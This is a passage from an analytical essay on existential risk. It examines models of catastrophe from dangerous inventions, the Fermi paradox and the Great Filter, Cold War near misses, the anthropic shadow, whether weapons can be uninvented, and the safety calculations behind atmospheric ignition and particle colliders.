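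The number of capable people would probably not stay constant, however. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, object that technology gets cheaper, so more people can afford the dangerous kind each year. They let the number of agents grow as n(t) = a·e^(kt), which makes the accumulated probability of catastrophe

P(T) = 1 − ∏ (1 − p)^n(t), with t running from 0 to T − 1.

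They calculate their figures with a simplified formula, 1 − (1 − p)^(T·n(T)), with p at one in 100,000, one agent at the start and k at 0.5. The accumulated risk is a little over 1 per cent after ten years, 14 per cent after fourteen and nearly 99 per cent after twenty. They infer that most of the danger would fall within a "dangerous decade", which might begin as early as the 2020s.

The paper is an unfinished draft that still contains the authors' queries to each other. In one, an author asks why they cannot use the shortcut instead of the product. The shortcut is wrong because it treats everyone active in the final year as though they had been active from the start. The product gives about 29 per cent after twenty years and does not reach 99 per cent until about year 25. The growth rate is also wrong, because e^(0.5t) doubles every 1.4 years and the authors meant it to double every two.

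The main result still holds after these corrections, but in a weaker form. For the accumulated risk to rise from 1.5 to 99 per cent, total exposure has to grow about 300-fold, which takes a little over eight doublings. If each doubling takes two years, the dangerous period lasts about sixteen years rather than a decade. A tenfold error in p would shift that period by only six or seven years, so under exponential growth the starting guess matters much less than one might expect.

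The outcome depends on whether the growth continues. Shovelain and Turchin themselves point out that smaller catastrophes would probably come before larger ones, and that a smaller one might halt technological progress before anybody could cause the worst. They also consider the case where p rises as the technology improves. Catastrophe then goes from unlikely to almost inevitable within a single doubling, but their expression for p, which is a probability, can exceed 1.

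All these models combine a few measured quantities with guesses about the ones that matter most. Researchers can count authors in PubMed and track the price of reading DNA. Shovelain and Turchin also borrow a figure for the distribution of wealth in the United States, which implies that halving a product's price triples the number of people who can buy it. But publishing on genetics or being able to afford the equipment does not make someone able to end civilization, and there is no data on what fraction of these people could. No one can measure p either, because nobody has ever committed such an act. Estimates for much smaller disasters have the same problem. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers, based on the judgement of its author, six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong track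 records. The models are best treated as calculations of what would follow if N and p had certain values.

### The silence of the sky

Human civilization has not ended, so its history cannot yet test these models, but evidence about other civilizations might. If technology reliably destroys its inventors, we should find no signs of other civilizations, and so far we have found none. The puzzle of their absence is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues in 1950, "Where are they?" Michael Hart sharpened it in 1975 by pointing out that a civilization whose probes moved at a tenth of the speed of light could send them throughout the galaxy in as little as 650,000 years. His upper limit was two million years, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). Either figure is a small fraction of the billions of years that other planets have had.

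In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) used the puzzle to argue about humanity's future. He listed nine steps from dead matter to a visible colonisation of space, among them a suitable star system, molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sex and big-brained animals that use tools. Humanity is at the eighth. Nothing among the billion trillion stars whose light could have reached us by now seems to have completed the ninth, so at least one step must be extremely improbable. We may have a long future if the hard steps are all behind us, though we would have been very lucky to get past them. If a hard step is still ahead, almost every civilisation that reaches our stage fails, and we should expect to fail too.

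A technological trapdoor that destroys nearly every civilization is a natural candidate for a late filter. Bostrom rules out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they would miss some civilizations. He also rules out ordinary social collapse, because a civilization could collapse a thousand times, recover each time, and still have reached Earth hundreds of millions of years ago.

Sotos's model seems to supply the necessary reliability only if the risk persists for many median lifetimes. With a constant yearly risk, half of the surviving civilizations die in each median lifetime, so about one in 10^24 remains after 80 of these. But suppose the median is a century and a civilization needs a thousand years to spread to other stars, where one disaster can no longer reach everybody. Only ten median lifetimes pass before then, so about one civilization in a thousand gets through. If the galaxy ever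 had millions of civilizations, thousands would have escaped.

The model also depends on p being similar for all civilizations. A species that is unusually peaceful, lives in one tightly governed colony or has a robust immune system might have a p close to zero, and would survive at its own rate regardless of the others. If one civilization in a million is like that, the filter can't reduce the fraction that survive to much below one in a million.

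Some writers therefore propose many hazards instead of a single common one. In *Fermi and Lotka*, the philosopher Kent Peacock (2018) doubts that any one danger could kill almost without fail at the same stage on almost every planet. He proposes that the number of species surviving n threats falls roughly as an inverse power of n, as the number of scientists with n publications does. He argues by analogy and doesn't derive the curve, which falls too slowly for its purpose. With the exponent of 2 that he borrows from the publication data, around one in a million species would still survive a thousand threats. Independent threats that each killed half of the remaining species would reach that level after only twenty. Still, he makes a good general point that many dangers together could keep advanced life rare without any particular discovery being a trapdoor.

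Hanson thought most of the filter probably lay in the evolution of life and intelligence. He considered it possible, though unlikely, that only one in a million worlds at our stage avoids nuclear war or ecological disaster, and even that would leave most of the filter unexplained. The risk to humanity could still be large if most of the filter lies in the past. In one illustration, he spreads the filter over eleven steps, each with about a 1 per cent chance of success, and one of those steps is humanity not destroying itself soon.

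Life's early start on Earth is weak evidence that life begins easily. We can only look back on a history in which every step needed to produce us succeeded, so the speed of a step is little guide to its difficulty. Hanson illustrates this with a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The last two locks would normally take 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare cases where all five open within the hour, these two take about 0.24 hours each, and nobody could tell from the timings which was harder.

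### How far the silence should move us

*Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) infers from optimistic assumptions about the origin of life, together with the lack of contact, that technological civilizations typically last no more than about 5,000 years. If each person able to destroy everything had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, 200 such people would be enough to make the average lifetime that short. But the paper also notes that if intelligent life arises less often, civilizations could last longer and we would still see no sign of them.

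Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that there was never much of a paradox to explain. Estimates of the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy usually come from the Drake equation,

N = R* · f_p · n_e · f_l · f_i · f_c · L.

Here N is the number of civilizations, not of dangerous people. The factors on the right are the rate of star formation, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per such star, the fractions of these that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and the average time a civilization stays detectable. People tend to put in a best guess for each factor and multiply, which treats every guess as certain.

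In a toy example, the chance of intelligent life at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Setting each factor to its midpoint of 0.1 makes the chance one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the probability that it has none is around 4 × 10^(−44). Drawing each factor at random from its range instead leaves the galaxy empty 21 per cent of the time, because several factors are sometimes small together, which makes their product tiny.

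The real uncertainties are far wider. Sandberg and colleagues represent the rate at which life begins with a distribution centred on a generous one origin per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. In their full model, the mean number of civilizations in the galaxy is 27 million but the median is 0.32. Before accounting for the lack of any detected signs of other civilizations, they find a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

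The silence raises the probability that we are alone to between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the galaxy, and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe. The low figures are based on the failure to find signals from a thousand nearby stars, which is weak evidence about a whole galaxy. The high figures are based on the absence of any settlement, and assume that advanced civilizations would spread. In every version, the silence mostly lowers the estimated chance that life arises, the factor we know least about. The median estimate of how long civilizations last drops by roughly half at most. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" concludes that the silence is "only very weak evidence" about whether we will soon go extinct.

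This conclusion partly reflects their assumption that at least 1 per cent of intelligent species become detectable, which nearly excludes a trapdoor that stops almost all of them before that point. They say the result could change if this fraction were radically uncertain. A reader who already takes a near-universal trapdoor seriously needs a calculation that allows for a much smaller fraction.

They also ran the model with everything except the origin of life set to the most optimistic value in the literature, which amounts to assuming no late filter. The model still gave a 41 per cent probability that we are alone in the galaxy, and 32 per cent that we are alone in the observable universe. Under a near-universal trapdoor, silence would be almost certain, so it is at most about two and a half to three times as likely with such a trapdoor as without one. Someone who initially gave the trapdoor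 a 10 per cent chance should therefore raise that to 26 per cent at most.

The true figure is probably lower, since we could fail to notice other civilizations even if there were no trapdoor. Astronomers have searched only a little, and interstellar travel may be harder than it looks. Some of the probability that the silence adds would also go to late filters that don't require anyone to discover a weapon, such as a permanent world dictatorship or a gradual decline in births. But *The Case for Technosignatures* (Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues, 2022) points out that machines can outlive their makers, and that a catastrophe short of extinction might only interrupt a civilization's signals. If so, a late filter would have to stop the machines' signals too, and keep any survivors from resuming their own, to explain the silence.

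All of this depends on not knowing how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion could fail if the uncertainty about the past steps shrank below about seven orders of magnitude. This is why Bostrom hopes Mars is sterile. If probes found life there that began independently of life on Earth, the origin of life could hardly be the rare step, and fossils of complex animals would rule out many of the later steps. More of the filter would then have to lie ahead of us.

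## What history shows about undoing and forgoing discoveries

Bostrom draws two claims from human history. The first is that humanity has avoided black balls without any special care or wisdom: "We have just been lucky." The second is that nobody could put a black ball back, because "we can invent but we cannot un-invent". The evidence for the first claim comes mainly from the Cold War. The second is harder to judge, because people have seldom tried to undo an invention, though they have sometimes tried to do without one.

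### Near misses in the Cold War

The world's nuclear arsenals peaked in 1986 at about 70,000 warheads, more than enough to devastate civilization. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US Navy crews dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer on board, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer, helped talk him out of it.

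In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the radars and satellites and found no sign of an attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five.

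Scholars still dispute how close such incidents came to causing war. Some argue that only a good deal of luck prevented a nuclear holocaust. Others answer that Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and that Soviet leaders would probably have waited for ground radars to confirm an attack. The torpedo story also depends heavily on one man's memory.

The fact that no war followed only partly settles this dispute. If each of the three incidents had carried a 50 per cent risk of war, the chance of avoiding war in all three would have been 12.5 per cent. At a 10 per cent risk each, it would have been 73 per cent, and at 1 per cent, 97 per cent. The absence of war is therefore some evidence that the risk per incident was below 50 per cent, but it hardly helps to distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 10 per cent risk, which would still have been appalling.

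### What survivors can infer from a clean record

If an earlier disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimating the risk of such disasters from their past frequency therefore systematically underestimates it. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could have survived to observe.

In their example, each period of history has a 50 per cent chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving each one. Half of all periods have no eruption, and another 5 per cent have one that humanity survives. Survivors will therefore tend to find eruptions in 0.05/0.55 of past periods, or one in eleven. The true rate is 5.5 times as high. If every eruption killed everyone, survivors would find no eruptions in their past, however common eruptions were.

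In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts this arithmetic but not the conclusion, pointing out that long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. Suppose survivors look back on 22 periods and find two eruptions. Their chance of surviving that long would have been about one in 500,000 if the true rate were 50 per cent per period, but about 15 per cent if it were one in eleven. Once they know that there were two eruptions, the chance of having survived both is one in a hundred whatever the underlying rate, so survival is no further evidence about that rate. Together, their survival and the record of two eruptions in 22 periods favour the lower rate by about 5,000 to one.

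Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched Earth from a safe distance. She could have seen humanity die out, so the shadow does not affect her, and she would conclude from the record that eruptions are rare. A human has the same evidence, except that he knows he is the human and not the Martian, and Thomas sees no reason for this to change the estimate. His argument depends on a disputed view about how to reason when one's own existence is part of the evidence. Still, the fact that we might not have been here to examine a long record is not by itself a reason to ignore it, and his case against the strong version of the shadow is persuasive.

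Even so, a short record without catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. The United States has had a nuclear-armed rival for 77 years, since the Soviet Union's first test in 1949. If the yearly risk of nuclear war had been 5 per cent, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been about 2 per cent. With a 1 per cent risk it would have been 46 per cent, and with a 0.1 per cent risk, 93 per cent. The record is good evidence against a 5 per cent risk but barely helps distinguish 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent, even though a 1 per cent yearly risk makes war more likely than not within 70 years. Anthropic shadow, the bias that arises because people can only observe histories they survived, matters less here because a nuclear war would probably leave people alive to record it.

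The record is even weaker evidence about inventions that nobody has made yet. Thomas's survivors can learn from the past because the chance of an eruption is the same in every period. A new weapon would introduce a new risk, and Thomas himself says that we have little evidence about new kinds of catastrophe.

The record also understates the danger of inventions because it counts only harm to the inventors' own civilizations. Bostrom knows of no human civilization that its own inventions destroyed rather than transformed. This excludes the indigenous societies that European ships and weapons destroyed, as well as the Neanderthals and Denisovans, whom the better technology of *Homo sapiens* probably helped drive to extinction. The inventors survived because the harm fell on other people. Their survival is less reassuring for a civilization that covers the whole planet, because its inventors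 may also be the victims.

### Whether people could uninvent the bomb

A technology depends on both explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, and tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not convey, such as how to ride a bicycle. Books can preserve explicit knowledge indefinitely, but a skill dies out if nobody practises or teaches it.

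In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that making nuclear weapons takes a great deal of tacit knowledge. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would be uninvented in an important but qualified sense. The physics would remain in textbooks, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of the craft.

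The physicists who planned the first bomb underestimated how much engineering it would take. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing a bomb would be easy once the plutonium was ready. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a later version of the study, the first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had thought trivial.

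MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, on unclassified matters only. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but said that even these left out major pieces of physics. They thought a prediction "pretty good" if the measured power of an explosion came within 25 per cent of it. They relied on judgement to decide which results to trust, and had learned that judgement from older colleagues and from seeing their designs tested. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

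Very few people had this judgement. The designers' estimates for the United States in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy people. Factories also relied on this judgement during production. They could not afford to discard or fully test every part with a nick or a scratch, so they asked the designers which flaws mattered. At the Livermore laboratory in California, designers handled 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each type of weapon.

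Countries with a good description of a nuclear bomb have still taken years to copy it, which suggests that written knowledge is not enough. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Stalin gave the work top priority, yet it took four years, slightly longer than the original American project. Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and still took five years. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and needed several years to master part of it.

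Iraq's nuclear weapons programme is a useful test because Iraq could buy much of the equipment that earlier programmes had to invent. It began in the mid-1970s with plenty of money, computers and published research, but had not produced a weapon by 1991. An Israeli air raid in 1981 caused part of the delay, and MacKenzie also blames a shortage of skilled people.

None of this evidence is decisive. Most of these countries also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, so the time they took does not show how long the design alone would have taken. Some of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to exaggerate how much their judgement depended on testing. But the minority who favoured a ban agreed about the role of judgement, and so did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had the most to gain from saying that the programs were enough. Tacit knowledge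 also seems to matter less for the step from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb, since three of the four countries known to have taken that step after the United States did so faster than the Americans had.

The most serious gap in this evidence is that the interviews concerned sophisticated weapons. Ted Taylor, the designer who told McPhee about a very simple bomb, later put his name to an analysis that gave more weight to the skills a terrorist group would need. But Taylor and his co-authors still thought that a group with enough plutonium or enriched uranium could succeed, and MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule this out. Their newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, nevertheless called the belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb "largely wrong", which is bolder than their evidence allows. They show that a gap of perhaps two generations would make rebuilding an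 arsenal slow and laborious, and other countries might notice the attempt before it succeeded.

Some nuclear weapons expertise could be lost even without disarmament. During a pause in testing that began in 1958, American designers came to trust their computer programs more, especially as senior staff left. A test after the pause showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected some of their weapons. Christopher Ford, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, warns that a former nuclear power may find its old skills "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence". Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) therefore treats disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system, including its materials, skills and institutions, to make returning to nuclear weapons as hard as possible.

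### Why a second attempt is easier

People who reinvent something have a great advantage over the first inventors because they know it can work. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) calls this kind of danger an "idea hazard" because a general idea can be enough for a capable developer to work out the details, and showing that something is possible makes others more likely to succeed.

After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into a crash programme. Britain's first test in 1952 weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build a bomb. The Americans had paid to make both plutonium and enriched uranium because they did not know in advance which would work. They then published the fact that they had made both, so later programmes could safely concentrate on one.

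Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how Livermore tested what someone could do with public knowledge alone. The laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design and asked them to design a credible bomb from unclassified sources. They did so within about three years. This is strong evidence that secrecy does not protect the basic idea of the bomb, but the physicists never had to build one.

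The historian Michael Aaron Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that lacking tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, costlier and more likely to fail early, but does not stop a determined state. He also notes that tacit knowledge does not stay tacit. The polymerase chain reaction, a standard way of copying DNA, at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine for it.

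Bostrom's claim that we cannot un-invent things is therefore right about ideas but only partly right about abilities. Abilities are easiest to lose when they depend on large teams and long training. Unfortunately, making a bomb as simple as the one in Bostrom's "easy nukes" story would take hardly any skill, so there would be little to lose.

### Biological weapons and tacit knowledge

The history of biological weapons programmes suggests that making these weapons takes more than a simple recipe. For *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists and found that programmes rarely achieved the results their sponsors expected, however much they spent. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so specialised experience matters a great deal.

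In an earlier article with the same main title, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that these difficulties constrained the small programmes of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as much as larger ones. Secrecy made the difficulties worse, because people who hide their work cannot easily share what they learn. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, writes that audiences almost always asked him why no large-scale biological attack had occurred if the process was so easy, and that he did not usually find his own answer satisfactory. He thinks Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book supplies a better one.

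Aum is the most worrying of these cases because it had money and trained scientists and wanted to kill on a large scale. Its biological attacks failed, but it kept trying, and its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who studied the cult in 2011 partly by interviewing former members, compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty. Aum's failures show that intention and money were not enough in the 1990s, but the necessary skill may not stay scarce, which is why AI's effect on it matters.

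### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Scientists can also keep a discovery from spreading, as Leo Szilard tried to do with the nuclear chain reaction. In the mid-1930s he patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After German chemists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, he asked physicists in America and France not to publish experiments relevant to a chain reaction.

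The attempt failed at first because one leading group did not join. In April 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published evidence that each fission released several neutrons, which suggested that a chain reaction was possible. Within days, scientists in Germany alerted their government to the possible military uses. No single authority could stop physicists in several countries from publishing, and each group had reason to fear that a rival would publish first and get the credit.

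Secrecy worked better in 1940, once war had made the danger obvious and American journals agreed to hold back sensitive papers. Szilard had also persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish their finding that very pure graphite was suitable for a reactor. German physicists, misled by their own measurements, turned to heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them, but it is probably the best example of Szilard's secrecy making a difference.

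The silence also suggested that the Americans had something to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Bostrom makes the general point in his paper on information hazards that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. Szilard's campaign gained some time at best. By then he was also urging the American government to develop the technology, so the aim had become to keep Germany from getting the bomb first, rather than to keep it from existing.

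### When people have held back

Biologists had more success in 1974, when Paul Berg and others called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until the next year, when a conference at Asilomar in California recommended safety precautions that would allow most of the work to resume. Few laboratories could yet do the experiments, and most of those depended on public funding. The scientists also expected the pause to be short. The pause delayed the work, but nobody gave up the technology, and the experiments soon became routine.

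President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and an international treaty meant to ban such weapons permanently followed in 1972. The United States could stop fairly easily because it had nuclear weapons and its military doubted that biological ones would be reliable. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme. The treaty had no inspection system, so a state could break it for years without being caught.

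People have also abandoned some inventions with little struggle. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* cites Project Orion, a plan for a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions, and Teller's proposal to dig seaports with hydrogen bombs. It argues that people can abandon a bad idea without forgetting it. This is true, but both projects had cheaper alternatives, and a 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. A weapon that gives its owner an advantage is much harder to abandon.

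In 2002 Bostrom wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks this is too dismissive. Public opposition has plausibly stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology, mostly by making them too expensive to develop. He argues that commercial potential depends on public sentiment as well as on the technology. He compares bans to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having.

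The comparison works better for some dangers than for others. Bostrom had already acknowledged that imperfect regulation may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a few violations do little damage. But a single breach could be fatal if the danger is a machine that copies itself in the wild. The cases above are of little help with this second kind of danger, because restraint in each was temporary, was incomplete or required little sacrifice. Scientists' restraint over mirror bacteria is too recent to count as an exception.

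### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom has a general reason for doubting that people can forgo a discovery for ever. His technological completion conjecture, which he discussed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. The conjecture concerns capabilities rather than particular devices, so it could be true even if nobody ever builds Orion, because ordinary rockets also reach orbit.

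The argument that neglected technologies will eventually be developed is that better instruments and deeper understanding in other fields will one day make them achievable with little effort, or open another route to them. Some evidence supports this. By the mid-1990s, a computer as fast as those in the American weapons laboratories of the early 1970s was easy and inexpensive to buy. The history of the polymerase chain reaction follows the same pattern. But Iraq's failure shows that buying the machines does not always provide the skill to use them.

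The conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people tried, or people might keep doing research but never develop a particular capability. History is poor evidence about either. The conjecture is about what happens eventually, so a delay of fifty years, or even a thousand, would not refute it. The long list of successful inventions does not confirm it either, because the list leaves out possible inventions that nobody ever made.

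The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that restraint has usually delayed a technology by years or decades when several capable groups want it and others have shown that it works. Ending research itself, the conjecture's exception, is not a good solution. Bostrom thinks that stopping all technological development could itself be an existential catastrophe, by causing permanent stagnation.

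Even if the conjecture is true, there may be no trapdoor, since the conjecture covers only capabilities that are possible. It also implies that people will eventually obtain an adequate defence against a given weapon, if one is possible and they survive long enough. Whether the weapon or the defence arrives first can then decide the outcome, which is the idea behind differential technological development.

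## Calculations of accidental catastrophe in physics

In a Type-0 accident, a misjudged experiment directly causes the catastrophe, so it makes no difference whether the weapon or the defence comes first. These accidents are the only candidate trapdoors whose danger anyone calculated in advance. Each time, physicists judged the experiment safe, and so far they have been right. It is less clear how much to trust such a calculation when an error could kill everyone.

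### Igniting the atmosphere

Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that in 1942 Edward Teller's calculations suggested the heat of an atomic bomb might start a runaway nuclear fusion reaction in the atmosphere. He took the calculations to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division of the Manhattan Project. They became convinced that such a reaction would not happen.

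Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in Los Alamos report LA-602. The report dates from August 1946, a year after the first test, so it may not match the wartime calculations exactly. The reaction they feared most was between two nitrogen nuclei. It can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The air loses most of this energy through electrons, which take it from the hot nuclei and radiate it when they swerve past other nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes instead of keeping the gas hot.

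Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that any two nuclei that came into contact would react, and that every reaction would release a large amount of energy. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the "safety factor", fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. No bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. If one did, the reaction would still die out once it had spread a few hundred metres, because light inside the hot region would collide with electrons and carry off even more of their energy.

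Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged a remote chance that "some other less simple mode of burning" could sustain itself. They thought the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made further work highly desirable. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide.

The often-quoted figure of three in a million for the risk comes from an interview published in 1959, not from this analysis. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been higher than that, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would give such a number. He asked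 Bethe, who replied through a colleague that Compton had probably made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

Later work supports Bethe. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory calculated that the oceans could ignite only if the water contained about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it does. Even then, igniting it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, compared with about 50 megatons for the largest bomb ever tested.

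### Castle Bravo

Weapons designers made a serious mistake in a similar calculation eight years after LA-602. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but the yield was 15. They had counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel and neglected the lithium-7, which also broke up and supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

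*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) classes this as a failure of the model rather than the theory. The designers understood the physics but left out an important reaction, even though the experiment was serious and they knew the stakes were high.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could have missed a whole reaction, as the Bravo designers did. The Bravo designers underestimated the bomb's energy by a factor of 2.5, and an error that large would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6. But the Bravo figure was a best guess, whereas LA-602 reached 1.6 only by assuming the worst about nitrogen, and only at temperatures that no bomb could produce in enough air. The comparison therefore does not show that the atmosphere was ever close to igniting.

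### Strangelets, black holes and vacuum decay

The question came up again with particle colliders, first the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York, which began operating in 2000, and then the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. Critics worried about three possible disasters.

A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A dangerous one would attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had converted the whole planet into strange matter. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the safety review that Brookhaven relied on, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues found that this would require four conditions, each of which they thought unlikely. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough, a collision would have to be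 able to make one, and the stable form of strange matter would have to be negatively charged.

A microscopic black hole might swallow the Earth if it did not evaporate first. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) could not make one, but some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space allow it. Stephen Hawking predicted that all black holes evaporate, and physicists expect any made at the LHC to do so almost instantly. Nobody has observed this evaporation.

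Vacuum decay would be worse than either, because it would destroy more than the Earth. If empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, a violent enough disturbance might create a bubble of the lower state. The bubble would expand at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

### What nature has already tested

The main evidence for safety is that similar collisions have occurred naturally for billions of years. Cosmic rays, which are mostly atomic nuclei from space, often hit the Earth with more energy than an LHC collision. CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimated that about 10^17 collisions would occur in each main detector over its planned lifetime. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays of at least equivalent energy have hit the Earth since it formed, which is equivalent to about a hundred thousand LHC programmes.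 Across all the stars in the visible universe, cosmic-ray collisions have been equivalent to about 10^31 programmes.

Natural collisions provide a very strong argument against colliders causing vacuum decay, because a bubble of decayed vacuum would spread just as destructively wherever it began. Piet Hut and Martin Rees calculated in 1983 that about 10^47 collisions comparable to RHIC's had taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. RHIC was to produce about 2 × 10^11.

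The cosmic-ray argument is weaker for strangelets and black holes. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, whatever it creates keeps moving at high speed and may pass through the Earth or break up. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can create something almost at rest, which the Earth could capture.

Physicists at CERN tried to close this gap for strangelets by considering cosmic rays that collide head-on in open space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so they calculated that the risk from RHIC was below two in a billion per year. But a strangelet that lasted only slightly longer than a ten-millionth of a second would decay before reaching a star, and might still do harm at RHIC. Jaffe and colleagues thought such exceptions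 far-fetched, but they relied on the theoretical case against strangelets instead.

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave a three-part argument that black holes made at the LHC would not destroy the Earth. Black holes should evaporate. If they did not, they should carry an electric charge, so the Earth and Sun would already have stopped and collected those made by cosmic rays. If they were both stable and neutral, very dense stars would still have stopped them. Any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed those stars long ago, yet many old ones survive. More powerful machines need a fresh analysis, and *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) provides one for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

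These calculations do not cover technology that goes beyond anything in nature. Physicists still do not know whether our vacuum is fully stable. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), the answer depends on the exact mass of the top quark, and some leading measurements lie within about one standard deviation of the boundary between stability and instability. Even an unstable vacuum should last far longer than the present age of the universe if nobody disturbs it.

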